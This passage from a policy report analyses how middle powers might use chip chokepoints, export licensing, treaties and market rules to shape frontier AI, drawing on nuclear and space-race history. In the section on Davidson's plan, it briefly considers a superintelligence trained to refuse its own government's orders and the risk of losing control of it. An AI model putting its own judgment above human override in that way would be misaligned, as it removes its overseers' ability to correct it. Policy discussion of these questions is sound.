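|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, Netherlands | All | A decade or more from a standing start | In law, but the machines contain American parts |
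| Advanced chip making, Taiwan | More than 90 per cent | Four to five years for one factory, longer for the whole industry | In law, but Taiwan needs American tools and weapons |
| High-bandwidth memory, South Korea | About four-fifths in 2025 | Two to four years for more American output | In law, but the factories use American tools and US troops defend the country |
| Photoresists for advanced chips, Japan | About nine-tenths | Several years | Largely, though Japan relies on American defence |
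| Energy and land for data centres, many countries | Small for any one host | One to three years for another site | Yes, but the chips inside are usually American |

ASML's position is the hardest to copy. Its EUV machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct onto the chip. Serious development began in the 1990s, but chipmakers did not use the machines in mass production until 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced the light but no working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

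Taiwan's share, reported in TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy*, reflects the position of one company, TSMC. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Taiwan requires TSMC to keep its newest technology in Taiwan, and in 2025 it rejected Commerce Secretary Lutnick's proposal to make half of America's chips in the United States. But in January 2026, Taiwan promised that its companies would invest $250 billion in American production in return for lower tariffs, giving up part of its future leverage to ease an immediate threat.

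South Korea has less leverage because the American company Micron already makes high-bandwidth memory. Expanding production would still take years, though, and many of Micron's factories are in Taiwan and Japan.

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan used its position against South Korea, another supplier, by tightening controls on sales of three chipmaking materials, including hydrogen fluoride and photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits). South Korea subsidised local makers and looked for other sellers. It had more success replacing hydrogen fluoride than photoresists, which are more complex. Between 2018 and 2022 Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 to 8 per cent, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from 93 to 77 per cent. Japan ended the controls in 2023.

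Energy and land are the inputs most like the commodities that Farrell and Newman exclude. A developer refused by one Gulf state can build in another, or in Texas. A host gains some leverage once a site is running because it could cut the power, but doing so would lose it the tenant and probably future chips. Electricity shortages in the United States temporarily make foreign sites more valuable, which helped the UAE obtain its chip agreement.

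### How Washington steered Dutch licensing

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports. In 2019, after American lobbying, it did not renew a licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has never sold one there. The next dispute was over immersion machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy official at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the dispute.

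In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023, and that June the Dutch announced that exporters would need licences for the most precise immersion machines. The Dutch still let ASML ship some of these machines to China until January 2024, and China's share of the company's sales doubled to 29 per cent in 2023. When American officials learned of the shipments, they complained, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences.

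In October 2023 Washington also claimed direct authority over somewhat less precise ASML machines if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government adopted matching controls in September 2024, which returned the licensing decisions to The Hague but left the restriction in place. In 2025 the Dutch extended their controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

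Dylan finds that the Netherlands would not have acted on this timetable without American pressure. The Dutch gained something, because American companies had accepted restrictions first, partly to win Dutch support. But the Americans could have imposed the broader foreign direct product rule from the start. When asked why they waited, former officials cited the value of alliances and the risk that European firms would stop using American parts, but not Dutch retaliation. ASML makes its EUV machines under an American government licence and gets their light sources from its San Diego subsidiary, so a Dutch embargo would have damaged ASML at least as much as its customers.

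The interviews are good evidence of what American officials feared, though people who prevailed in a negotiation may underrate the other side. They also concern the dispute over sales to China. Cutting off ASML's American and Taiwanese customers to keep Dutch access to AI models would be far more drastic, and no government has tried it.

China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its products, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The chips were cheap and old, but carmakers could not replace them within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

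### Whether the leverage will last

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, think leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost every future they examine, and most valuable when AI advances fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap ones.

Because computing power is growing quickly, a chip embargo could soon set a leader back. If installed computing power grows as fast as Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year, a leader that received no new chips for a year would have 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 per cent, of the computing power it had expected. After two years it would have 16 per cent. The actual loss would be smaller, because the calculation excludes production in the United States and a real embargo would have gaps. Still, a leader in a close race could hardly accept a loss on this scale, even if it could rebuild the supply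 chain in five years.

The opposing argument is that leaders rebuild supply chains when they feel threatened, and that an open threat would hasten this. The Atomic Energy Commission paid higher prices for domestic ore for years. American and Chinese companies are already spending heavily on chip factories, and advanced AI might speed up the engineering. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will frustrate middle powers' hopes of autonomy and that their gap with the great powers may grow.

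Much of this disagreement is about timing. A monopoly that lasts five years is worth a great deal if the decisive advances in AI come within three, and much less if they take fifteen. Retaliation is the harder problem for the optimists, because most of the states that control chokepoints depend on American military protection. Acting together would make it harder for the United States to isolate one of them, but Japan has already used a chokepoint against South Korea in a dispute between the two.

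### Binding a leader in advance

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the British organisation Forethought, proposes that liberal democracies with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, use this leverage before it disappears. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and fears that the United States could then ignore or dominate its allies. Under his plan, these democracies would first demand access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. In exchange they would buy shares in the developers, build secure data centres for them and support American foreign policy.

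Davidson thinks these states should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refused. They might also demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access after becoming too strong to need allies.

If these measures fail, Davidson wants the allies to insist that American developers train a superintelligence to refuse any order to attack the allies or take away their sovereignty. The United States would accept this limit while it still needed chips and diplomatic support. He suggests the limit could be set to last only two years, to cover a period in which AI might improve itself through better software alone. After that, developers would need more hardware again, and the allies would regain leverage from their hold on the supply chain.

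Davidson himself raises the main objection. The limit would bind the United States only if its government could not remove it by retraining the model, building another or changing the law. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI system, which voters and officials might well think insane. Inspectors would also find it hard to verify that the government could not remove the limit, since they would have to judge who would win a struggle between the AI and the people trying to override it. A time limit would make the transfer less drastic but would not solve the verification problem.

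One critic replied that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably follow human intentions, and that it would be pointless to increase the risk of losing control of one to divide its benefits more fairly. Davidson accepts that there might also be more fighting and racing among several strong powers than under a single dominant one, but replies that a world under one government has no protection if that government's political system fails.

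Davidson admits that the threat to turn to China lies far outside current politics, and Dylan's interviewees could hardly imagine the Dutch retaliating even in a trade dispute. Carrying out the threat would also require Japan, South Korea or Taiwan to arm the power that they rely on the United States to deter. Exchanging data centres for guaranteed access to the best models is more realistic, because American developers need sites and electricity now. The Gulf states have made similar agreements, but in return for chips, with no promise of continued access to the best models.

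## Shaping the international rules

Few non-leading states control a chokepoint, but nearly all of them can vote in international organisations. In the nuclear and space races, they used those votes to help write the rules that bound them and to win promises from the leading powers in return.

### The Irish resolutions

In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to address the danger of more states getting nuclear weapons. Ireland was neutral and had no nuclear industry. The paragraph describing the danger won 37 votes with none against, but 44 delegations abstained, and Aiken withdrew the proposal. His new versions in 1959 and 1960 each won 68 votes with none against. The United States abstained in 1960, when it was considering giving its NATO allies a share in nuclear weapons. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a third resolution.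 It called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire any.

Those two duties became the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Aiken's wording was easier for Washington to accept because it let American allies host nuclear warheads as long as Americans controlled them. It also helped that both leading states wanted the rule, since it would stop other states from catching up with them.

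### The Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain

The negotiations took place in Geneva, in a disarmament committee that included eight states outside both alliances, among them India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts they had worked out between themselves. The other members then spent months pressing for changes.

| | American and Soviet drafts, August 1967 | Final treaty, 1968 | Among those pressing for the change |
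|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | A mention in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Mexico, Sweden |
| Peaceful use | A right to nuclear energy and to share in information | Also a right to share in equipment and materials, with regard for poorer regions | Mexico, Nigeria |
| Term | Unlimited | 25 years, then a conference to decide on an extension | Italy, West Germany |
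| Reviews | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if most members want them | Sweden |

In return, the non-nuclear members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspection of all their nuclear material. The nuclear members didn't have to accept inspectors, although the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants. The offer answered a complaint from West Germany and others that inspections would burden only their industries. Non-nuclear states also wanted a promise of protection, but got only a Security Council resolution of June 1968. In it, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain said they would seek immediate Council action, which each of them could veto, if anyone threatened a member with nuclear weapons.

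India had helped draft the principles for the negotiations but refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its delegate, V. C. Trivedi, argued that a fair treaty would also stop the nuclear states from adding to their arsenals. The treaty recognised as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. This included China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, but permanently excluded India. In 1967 India sought security guarantees from Washington, Moscow and London but received no firm commitment. India lost much of its nuclear trade because it refused to sign, though suppliers exempted it from their rules in 2008 without requiring it to join.

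### How far the leaders kept their promises

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Treaty members received help with reactors, but groups of supplier states restricted enrichment and reprocessing technology. Iran and others argue that this breaks the treaty's promise of access to nuclear technology for peaceful use.

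The leaders kept the disarmament promise least well. The world's nuclear stockpile grew from about 38,000 warheads in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sued the nuclear powers at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate. Of these, only Britain, India and Pakistan accepted the court's authority. The judges split eight to eight on the British case, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss it.

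The Non-Proliferation Treaty's limited term gave non-nuclear members one chance to demand more. When the term ended in 1995, they could have extended the treaty for a fixed period and kept the threat of letting it lapse. The United States wanted the treaty to become permanent and lobbied governments one at a time. Venezuela dropped its support for a limited extension, and its ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned. Ministers from the non-aligned countries met at Bandung in Indonesia during the extension conference but could not agree on a common position. South Africa helped arrange a compromise that made the treaty permanent in exchange for stronger reviews and a promise to conclude a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments signed the test ban on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never taken effect.

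In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it binds only states that had already renounced such weapons.

### Claims to the geostationary orbit

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stand still in the sky and ground antennas can point at it permanently. This makes the geostationary orbit especially useful for communications. Satellites that use the same frequencies must be spaced apart. At a spacing of two degrees, for example, 180 fit in the orbit. In the 1970s the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, gave priority to whoever registered first, which favoured states that already had satellites.

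On 3 December 1976 eight equatorial states, including Colombia, Indonesia, Kenya and Zaire, declared in Bogotá that they owned the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory and that foreign satellites would need their permission to stay there. They argued that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below it. Other states answered that the gravity comes from the whole planet, and that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of space. The equatorial states could not remove satellites or prevent launches, so operators ignored the claim.

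Poorer states did better in the ITU, where each member has one vote. The leading powers needed the organisation because it kept other countries' transmitters from interfering with their satellites. In 1982 members wrote the special needs of developing countries into the ITU's convention, and in 1988 a conference reserved at least one orbital position for every member, with 800 megahertz of spectrum for a national service. A state keeps its reservation even if it has no satellite.

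The reservation has limited value. Many states cannot afford a satellite, and commercial operators prefer frequencies outside the plan, where rights still go to whoever registers first. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, exploited that rule by registering claims to sixteen positions around 1990. It kept about half a dozen after Intelsat and others protested, and leased some of them to satellite companies. The plan also does not cover low orbits, where SpaceX now operates most of the world's working satellites.

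### The September 2026 call for control

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement on frontier AI. Leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed it at its launch, among them those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

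1. Companies should submit models to mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get the expertise to evaluate AI.
3. UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross an agreed threshold.

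Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers that model, within the UN, but wants to leave the form open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. The statement does not ask anyone to halt or slow research, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays Politico's reporting.

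Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws on AI and hacking now and to make developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

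The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the frontier AI control call, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker his own global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. On 12 November his AI minister agreed with Norway to look for ways the two countries' initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

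Aiken also began with a non-binding text. But both superpowers gained from a rule against new nuclear states, whereas rules on frontier models would mainly restrict American and Chinese companies. Some of those companies have been more willing to sign than their governments. On 9 November OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain in a declaration in Paris. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of test methods and results (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Google, Meta and xAI did not sign at its launch. The declaration has no penalties, but an agreed way of testing would make any later law easier to write and enforce.

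### The UN panel and the talks between the leaders

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write reports that summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July. These bodies give governments without AI researchers a source of advice that neither leading state runs, but they cannot inspect a model or require a company to hand over information.

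The United States and China prefer to discuss AI with each other. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported. No other state takes part, though an accident with an American or Chinese model could harm any of them. Washington and Moscow also settled the main text of the NPT in private, but they then had to take it to a committee where Mexico and Sweden could amend it, because the treaty was useless unless other states joined. A Chinese-American agreement on frontier models could work without any other signatures, so other states would have less chance to change it.

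Poorer states have also had little part in some of the rules that middle powers have written. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, but Schwab and colleagues note that none was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. By contrast, the Geneva committee of the 1960s included Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India and Nigeria. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation offers poorer states a say in AI standards, but under Chinese leadership.

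### The EU's powers over AI models

Among non-leading jurisdictions, the European Union has the strongest rules for frontier developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, take a model off the EU market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

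Other governments have AI rules, but most of these are not binding. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions for duties in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were binding. Most jurisdictions have also set up bodies to evaluate AI, though almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

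Whether EU rules change models elsewhere depends on whether developers comply by changing the model itself. Schwab and colleagues set out the view that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra risk documents only for Europe, so the rules don't change models elsewhere. The opposing view is that the EU's code of practice for developers requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Anthropic's release of one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards, gives some support to the first view. A developer that can vary its safeguards by customer can probably also vary them by country, although it has less reason to vary the tests and fixes it completes before release.

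Leicht is more sceptical. He argues that the AI Act has faltered, that enforcing it against American developers is politically fragile, and that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. The Commission's record under American pressure is mixed, and its powers over AI models are too new to show whether enforcement would last.

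### Safety conditions on combined markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want more countries to set conditions on access to their markets, as the EU does. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members admit only AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on this agenda, including limits that no developer may cross, by the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

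Together these countries produce nearly 30 per cent of the world's output, so a developer would lose a lot by refusing. Testing costs little compared with training a model, and several developers accepted independent evaluation in principle in Paris. But companies can withhold products too. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU and Meta withheld some of its new models there, both citing European rules. A hospital may suffer more from losing a model than the developer does from losing the hospital's fees. The plan is most likely to work if the conditions are cheap to meet and the same everywhere, because a developer then gains little by staying away.

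Members would also face Trump's threat of tariffs and chip restrictions over digital rules. The EU has some protection because its members set tariffs and regulate models jointly, so Washington cannot offer Germany a separate trade deal. Brazil and South Korea would face such a threat alone.

### The "Vassal's Wager" and a treaty without the leaders

A more radical plan starts from what a middle power can expect if a leader builds superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls it a "Vassal's Wager" to back one superpower and hope that it will respect its ally's sovereignty after it wins. The strategy succeeds only if that superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If, for illustration, these conditions were independent and had chances of 60, 80 and 80 per cent, the chance of meeting all three would be about 38 per cent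 (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the superpower broke its promises.

The writers behind that argument have since drafted a treaty for middle powers, known as the ASI Prevention proposal after "artificial superintelligence". Its members would try to stop any state from developing superintelligence, including the United States and China, by four means:

- **Trade restrictions.** Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
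- **Escalating penalties.** A state that pursued dangerous AI research outside the treaty's inspections would face stricter export controls, then sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Joint escalation.** The treaty would tie each penalty to a published limit, and all members would impose it together, so that they shared any retaliation.
- **Self-defence.** Members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which could justify force.

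The inspections could follow *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify compliance. That plan relies on the United States and China to lead. The middle-power treaty is meant to push them to do so, since each would gain an advantage over the other by joining the coalition first.

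Tom Davidson's plan, published by Forethought, starts from the same fear but has allies help the United States in return for guarantees. The treaty would set its members against both leaders. If it failed, they would face a superpower that had superintelligence and regarded them as opponents, whereas an ally would have some goodwill. The choice between the treaty and Davidson's plan depends on how much a government thinks that goodwill would be worth.

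### Who would have to join

The treaty would take effect when its members had at least 20 per cent of world output (about $23 trillion) and 20 per cent of world population (about 1.6 billion people). The table uses rounded figures for 2025 and starts from the signatories of the September statement. This is a generous starting point, because the statement requires far less of them than the treaty would.

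| Members | Output | Share of world output | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's 27 members | $21 trillion | 18% | 450 million | 5% |
| These and the 12 other countries that signed at the launch | $29 trillion | 25% | 770 million | 9% |
| These 39 and India | $34 trillion | 29% | 2.2 billion | 27% |
| The 39 with Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines instead of India | $36 trillion | 30% | 1.8 billion | 21% |

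Rich states can meet the output threshold almost by themselves, but meeting the population threshold requires India or several other large developing countries. In the coalition with India, losing India would cut the population share to 9 per cent, and losing the EU would cut the output share to about 11 per cent. In the coalition without India, losing any one of the five large developing countries would take the population share below 20 per cent. To still meet both thresholds after losing any single member, counting the EU as one, a coalition would need something like the original 39 states plus India, those five countries, Britain, Japan and South Korea. This coalition would have about 43 per cent of the world's output and 42 per cent of its population.

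### Picking members off one by one

Each leader would have strong reasons to keep a coalition below the threshold, and could do so by winning over one or two large states. Canada gave up its digital services tax in two days. Mexico sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States and could hardly resist longer. India has held out better. In August 2025 Trump raised the tariff on most Indian goods to 50 per cent because India was buying Russian oil, and India kept buying for months before the two governments announced a deal in February 2026. Washington can also reward a state for staying out with chips, lower tariffs or access to the best models. It has already used a single letter to stop foreigners from using an American model, and could do the same to one country.

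The threshold offers some protection because members have no obligations until the treaty takes effect. A government can therefore sign early without provoking much retaliation, and each signature leaves the next state to sign less isolated. But the pressure then shifts to the last states needed to reach the threshold, which can demand the largest concessions from both sides. Supporters of the plan have suggested heavy penalties for leaving, which might hold a coalition together but would also discourage states from joining. They admit that the coalition would last only if governments truly believed superintelligence could destroy their states. Reluctance to make the NPT permanent was not enough to keep the non-aligned countries together in 1995.

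The 20 per cent thresholds also measure the wrong kind of strength, because they leave out control over chips and computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft inspection treaty, argues that a partial coalition could work if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. The 39 countries and India include the Netherlands, which could stop sales of ASML's chipmaking machines, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. Without Taiwan and South Korea, which both depend on the United States for their defence, the coalition could not stop the supply of new AI chips and memory.

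The trade restrictions would also hurt members long before they hurt the leaders. A ban on American and Chinese AI services would immediately leave members' companies and ministries with weaker models. The leaders would lose sales but keep their data centres, and a government that expected to win a decisive advantage within a few years might accept the loss. The proposal acknowledges this and therefore includes the use of force. International law allows self-defence against an armed attack, but few governments would accept that a training run counts as one. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would also risk nuclear retaliation.

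## What differs between bombs, rockets and AI

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear history, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the draft treaties on superintelligence. A lesson from the nuclear or space race applies to AI only if AI shares the property that made the lesson true. Britain's bomb was useful even though the American one was better, because a bomb is no less destructive when another country builds a bigger one. It is unclear whether a national AI model would keep its value when another country builds a better one.

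| | Bombs | Rockets | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an old version | Lasts for decades if the weapon can still reach its target | Lasts for the same satellites, at a higher price than newer rockets | Lasts for routine work, fades against rivals with newer models |
| Owned or rented | Owned, sometimes with foreign servicing | Owned launchers or single launches bought from others | Hosted models rented; copies of open-weight models owned |
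| Who controls it | Governments | Governments, later also companies | Companies, under their home government's law |
| Ease of copying | Designs leak, but every bomb needs new material | Hard, even with a design | A finished model copies like any file, but needs chips to run |
| Visibility | Tests are obvious, plants less so | Launches are obvious | Large data centres are obvious, but not what they compute |
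| Speed of the frontier | Fast until about 1960, then slow | Fast until about 1970, then slow until reusable rockets | Doubling every few months on one measure |
| One leader beyond challenge | An American monopoly lasted four years | Never happened | Disputed |

### How long an old version stays useful

A bomb does not become obsolete because another country builds a better one. Britain's first bomb had about a four-hundredth of the power of the American thermonuclear device of the same year, but it was still more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Better defences can make a bomb obsolete, as Britain found when Soviet air defences began to threaten its bombers. Rockets also become obsolete slowly, and Russia still sends crews into orbit on a descendant of the missile that launched Sputnik.

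Whether a less advanced AI model is still useful depends on the task. A model that translates official letters well enough this year will do so next year. A model that looks for flaws in a power company's software has to find them before an attacker's model does, so its value depends on how far ahead the attacker's model is.

If the best models double in capability every *d* months and a state's best available model is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of roughly 2<sup>L/d</sup>.

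The usual source for *d* is METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites METR's estimate that this horizon doubled every seven months. Progress has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months.

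Estimates of *L* for open-weight models vary more. Epoch AI found in late 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average, while Tran cites an estimate of five to twelve months. Späth compares the pattern to a rubber band, because open models have repeatedly closed the gap within months. He expects its future to depend on how well companies protect their best models and how well other developers can reproduce them more cheaply.

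| Lag behind the leader | *d* = 3 months | *d* = 4 months | *d* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

If the doubling time is four months, a state four months behind trails by a factor of 2, and a state twelve months behind trails by a factor of 8 (2<sup>12/4</sup>). At the older doubling time of seven months, a twelve-month lag is a factor of about 3.3.

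These numbers are only an illustration. A model that can finish an eight-hour task is not eight times as valuable as one that can finish a one-hour task, and METR's tasks are mostly software work. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026. The formula assumes a constant lag, but a new release can halve it overnight, and a decision to stop publishing models can lengthen the gap.

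An eightfold difference also matters more in some uses than in others. It may not matter to a ministry that only needs adequate summaries, just as a 400-fold difference did not make the British bomb useless. In hacking, a twofold difference could decide which side finds a flaw first.

### Rented models and the companies that own them

A state with its own bomb can still use it after breaking with its supplier. Even Britain's Trident force, which relies on a shared missile stock, would probably keep working for months after such a break. A hosted AI model stops working when its provider shuts it off, as happened in June 2026.

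The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) argues that a government with legal power over a developer also controls that developer's models, in whatever country they run. China has the same power over its developers, who must register their models with the state before public release. The argument fits hosted models well but open-weight models poorly, because neither Washington nor Beijing can easily control a copy on a foreign ministry's own computers. Either government could still stop a company from publishing the next version.

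Ownership is therefore much easier in AI than it was in the nuclear race, but it gives a state less. France spent fifteen years reaching its first nuclear test and then had a weapon it could keep. A ministry can download an open-weight model within a day and keep it for good, but it will want a better one within a year or two. Chatham House prefers foreign open models to proprietary ones but still counts the open ones as a possible source of dependence.

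Ownership also differs. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs, and private companies could not own reactor fuel until 1964. Allies that wanted American nuclear technology dealt with the government that owned it, so Kennedy could settle the Polaris sale with Macmillan in a few days at Nassau. An ally that wants lasting access to an AI model needs the consent of both the company that owns it and that company's government.

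Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, gives an example of each kind of refusal. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there, and Ukraine had no legal way to compel him. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs announced that, at the White House's request, it would indefinitely withhold its images of Iran and the surrounding war zone. Its customers lost access even though they had no dispute with the company.

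Private ownership can also help foreign buyers. A company that sells worldwide loses money when its government restricts exports, so it has a reason to lobby on behalf of its foreign customers. The Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency, never had that reason. Combustion Engineering taught Korean engineers to design reactors because it needed orders. Developers of frontier AI models are less likely to sell their design knowledge, because they compete with each other mainly on their models.

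### Copying and detection

Leading powers have never kept nuclear secrets for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas of an advanced AI project would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

Even with stolen knowledge of the bomb, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and make plutonium, and every additional warhead took more material. Rocket engines are no easier to copy. India, for example, spent two decades working from a Russian design.

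A finished AI model is much easier to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can skip the training, but running the model for many users still requires a large number of chips. Hatz cites an analysis by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who find no nuclear equivalent to the spread of trained parameters and warn that this spread could undermine controls on hardware.

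AI models are easy to copy, which helps states that want open models but weakens the kind of promise the Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but a state that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy.

Nuclear and space programmes have also been easier to observe than AI development. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, and the United States knew about the bomb within weeks. Radar tracks rocket launches. Enrichment plants are easier to hide than tests or launches, as Iraq showed before 1991. An AI data centre with tens of thousands of chips uses so much power that it is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot tell from the building whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

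Even an honest count of chips would not show who is ahead in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. They fear that two states could each believe they were stronger and go to war. Poor measurement also makes it harder for smaller states to bargain with an AI capability they have not finished developing. North Korea could trade a freeze on its reactor in 1994 because inspectors could see the reactor and count its fuel rods.

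Mauricio Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, is more optimistic. He argues that inspecting AI could become about as manageable as inspecting nuclear weapons if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, but the few companies that make the best chips could record where they go.

### Whether adoption matters more than leading

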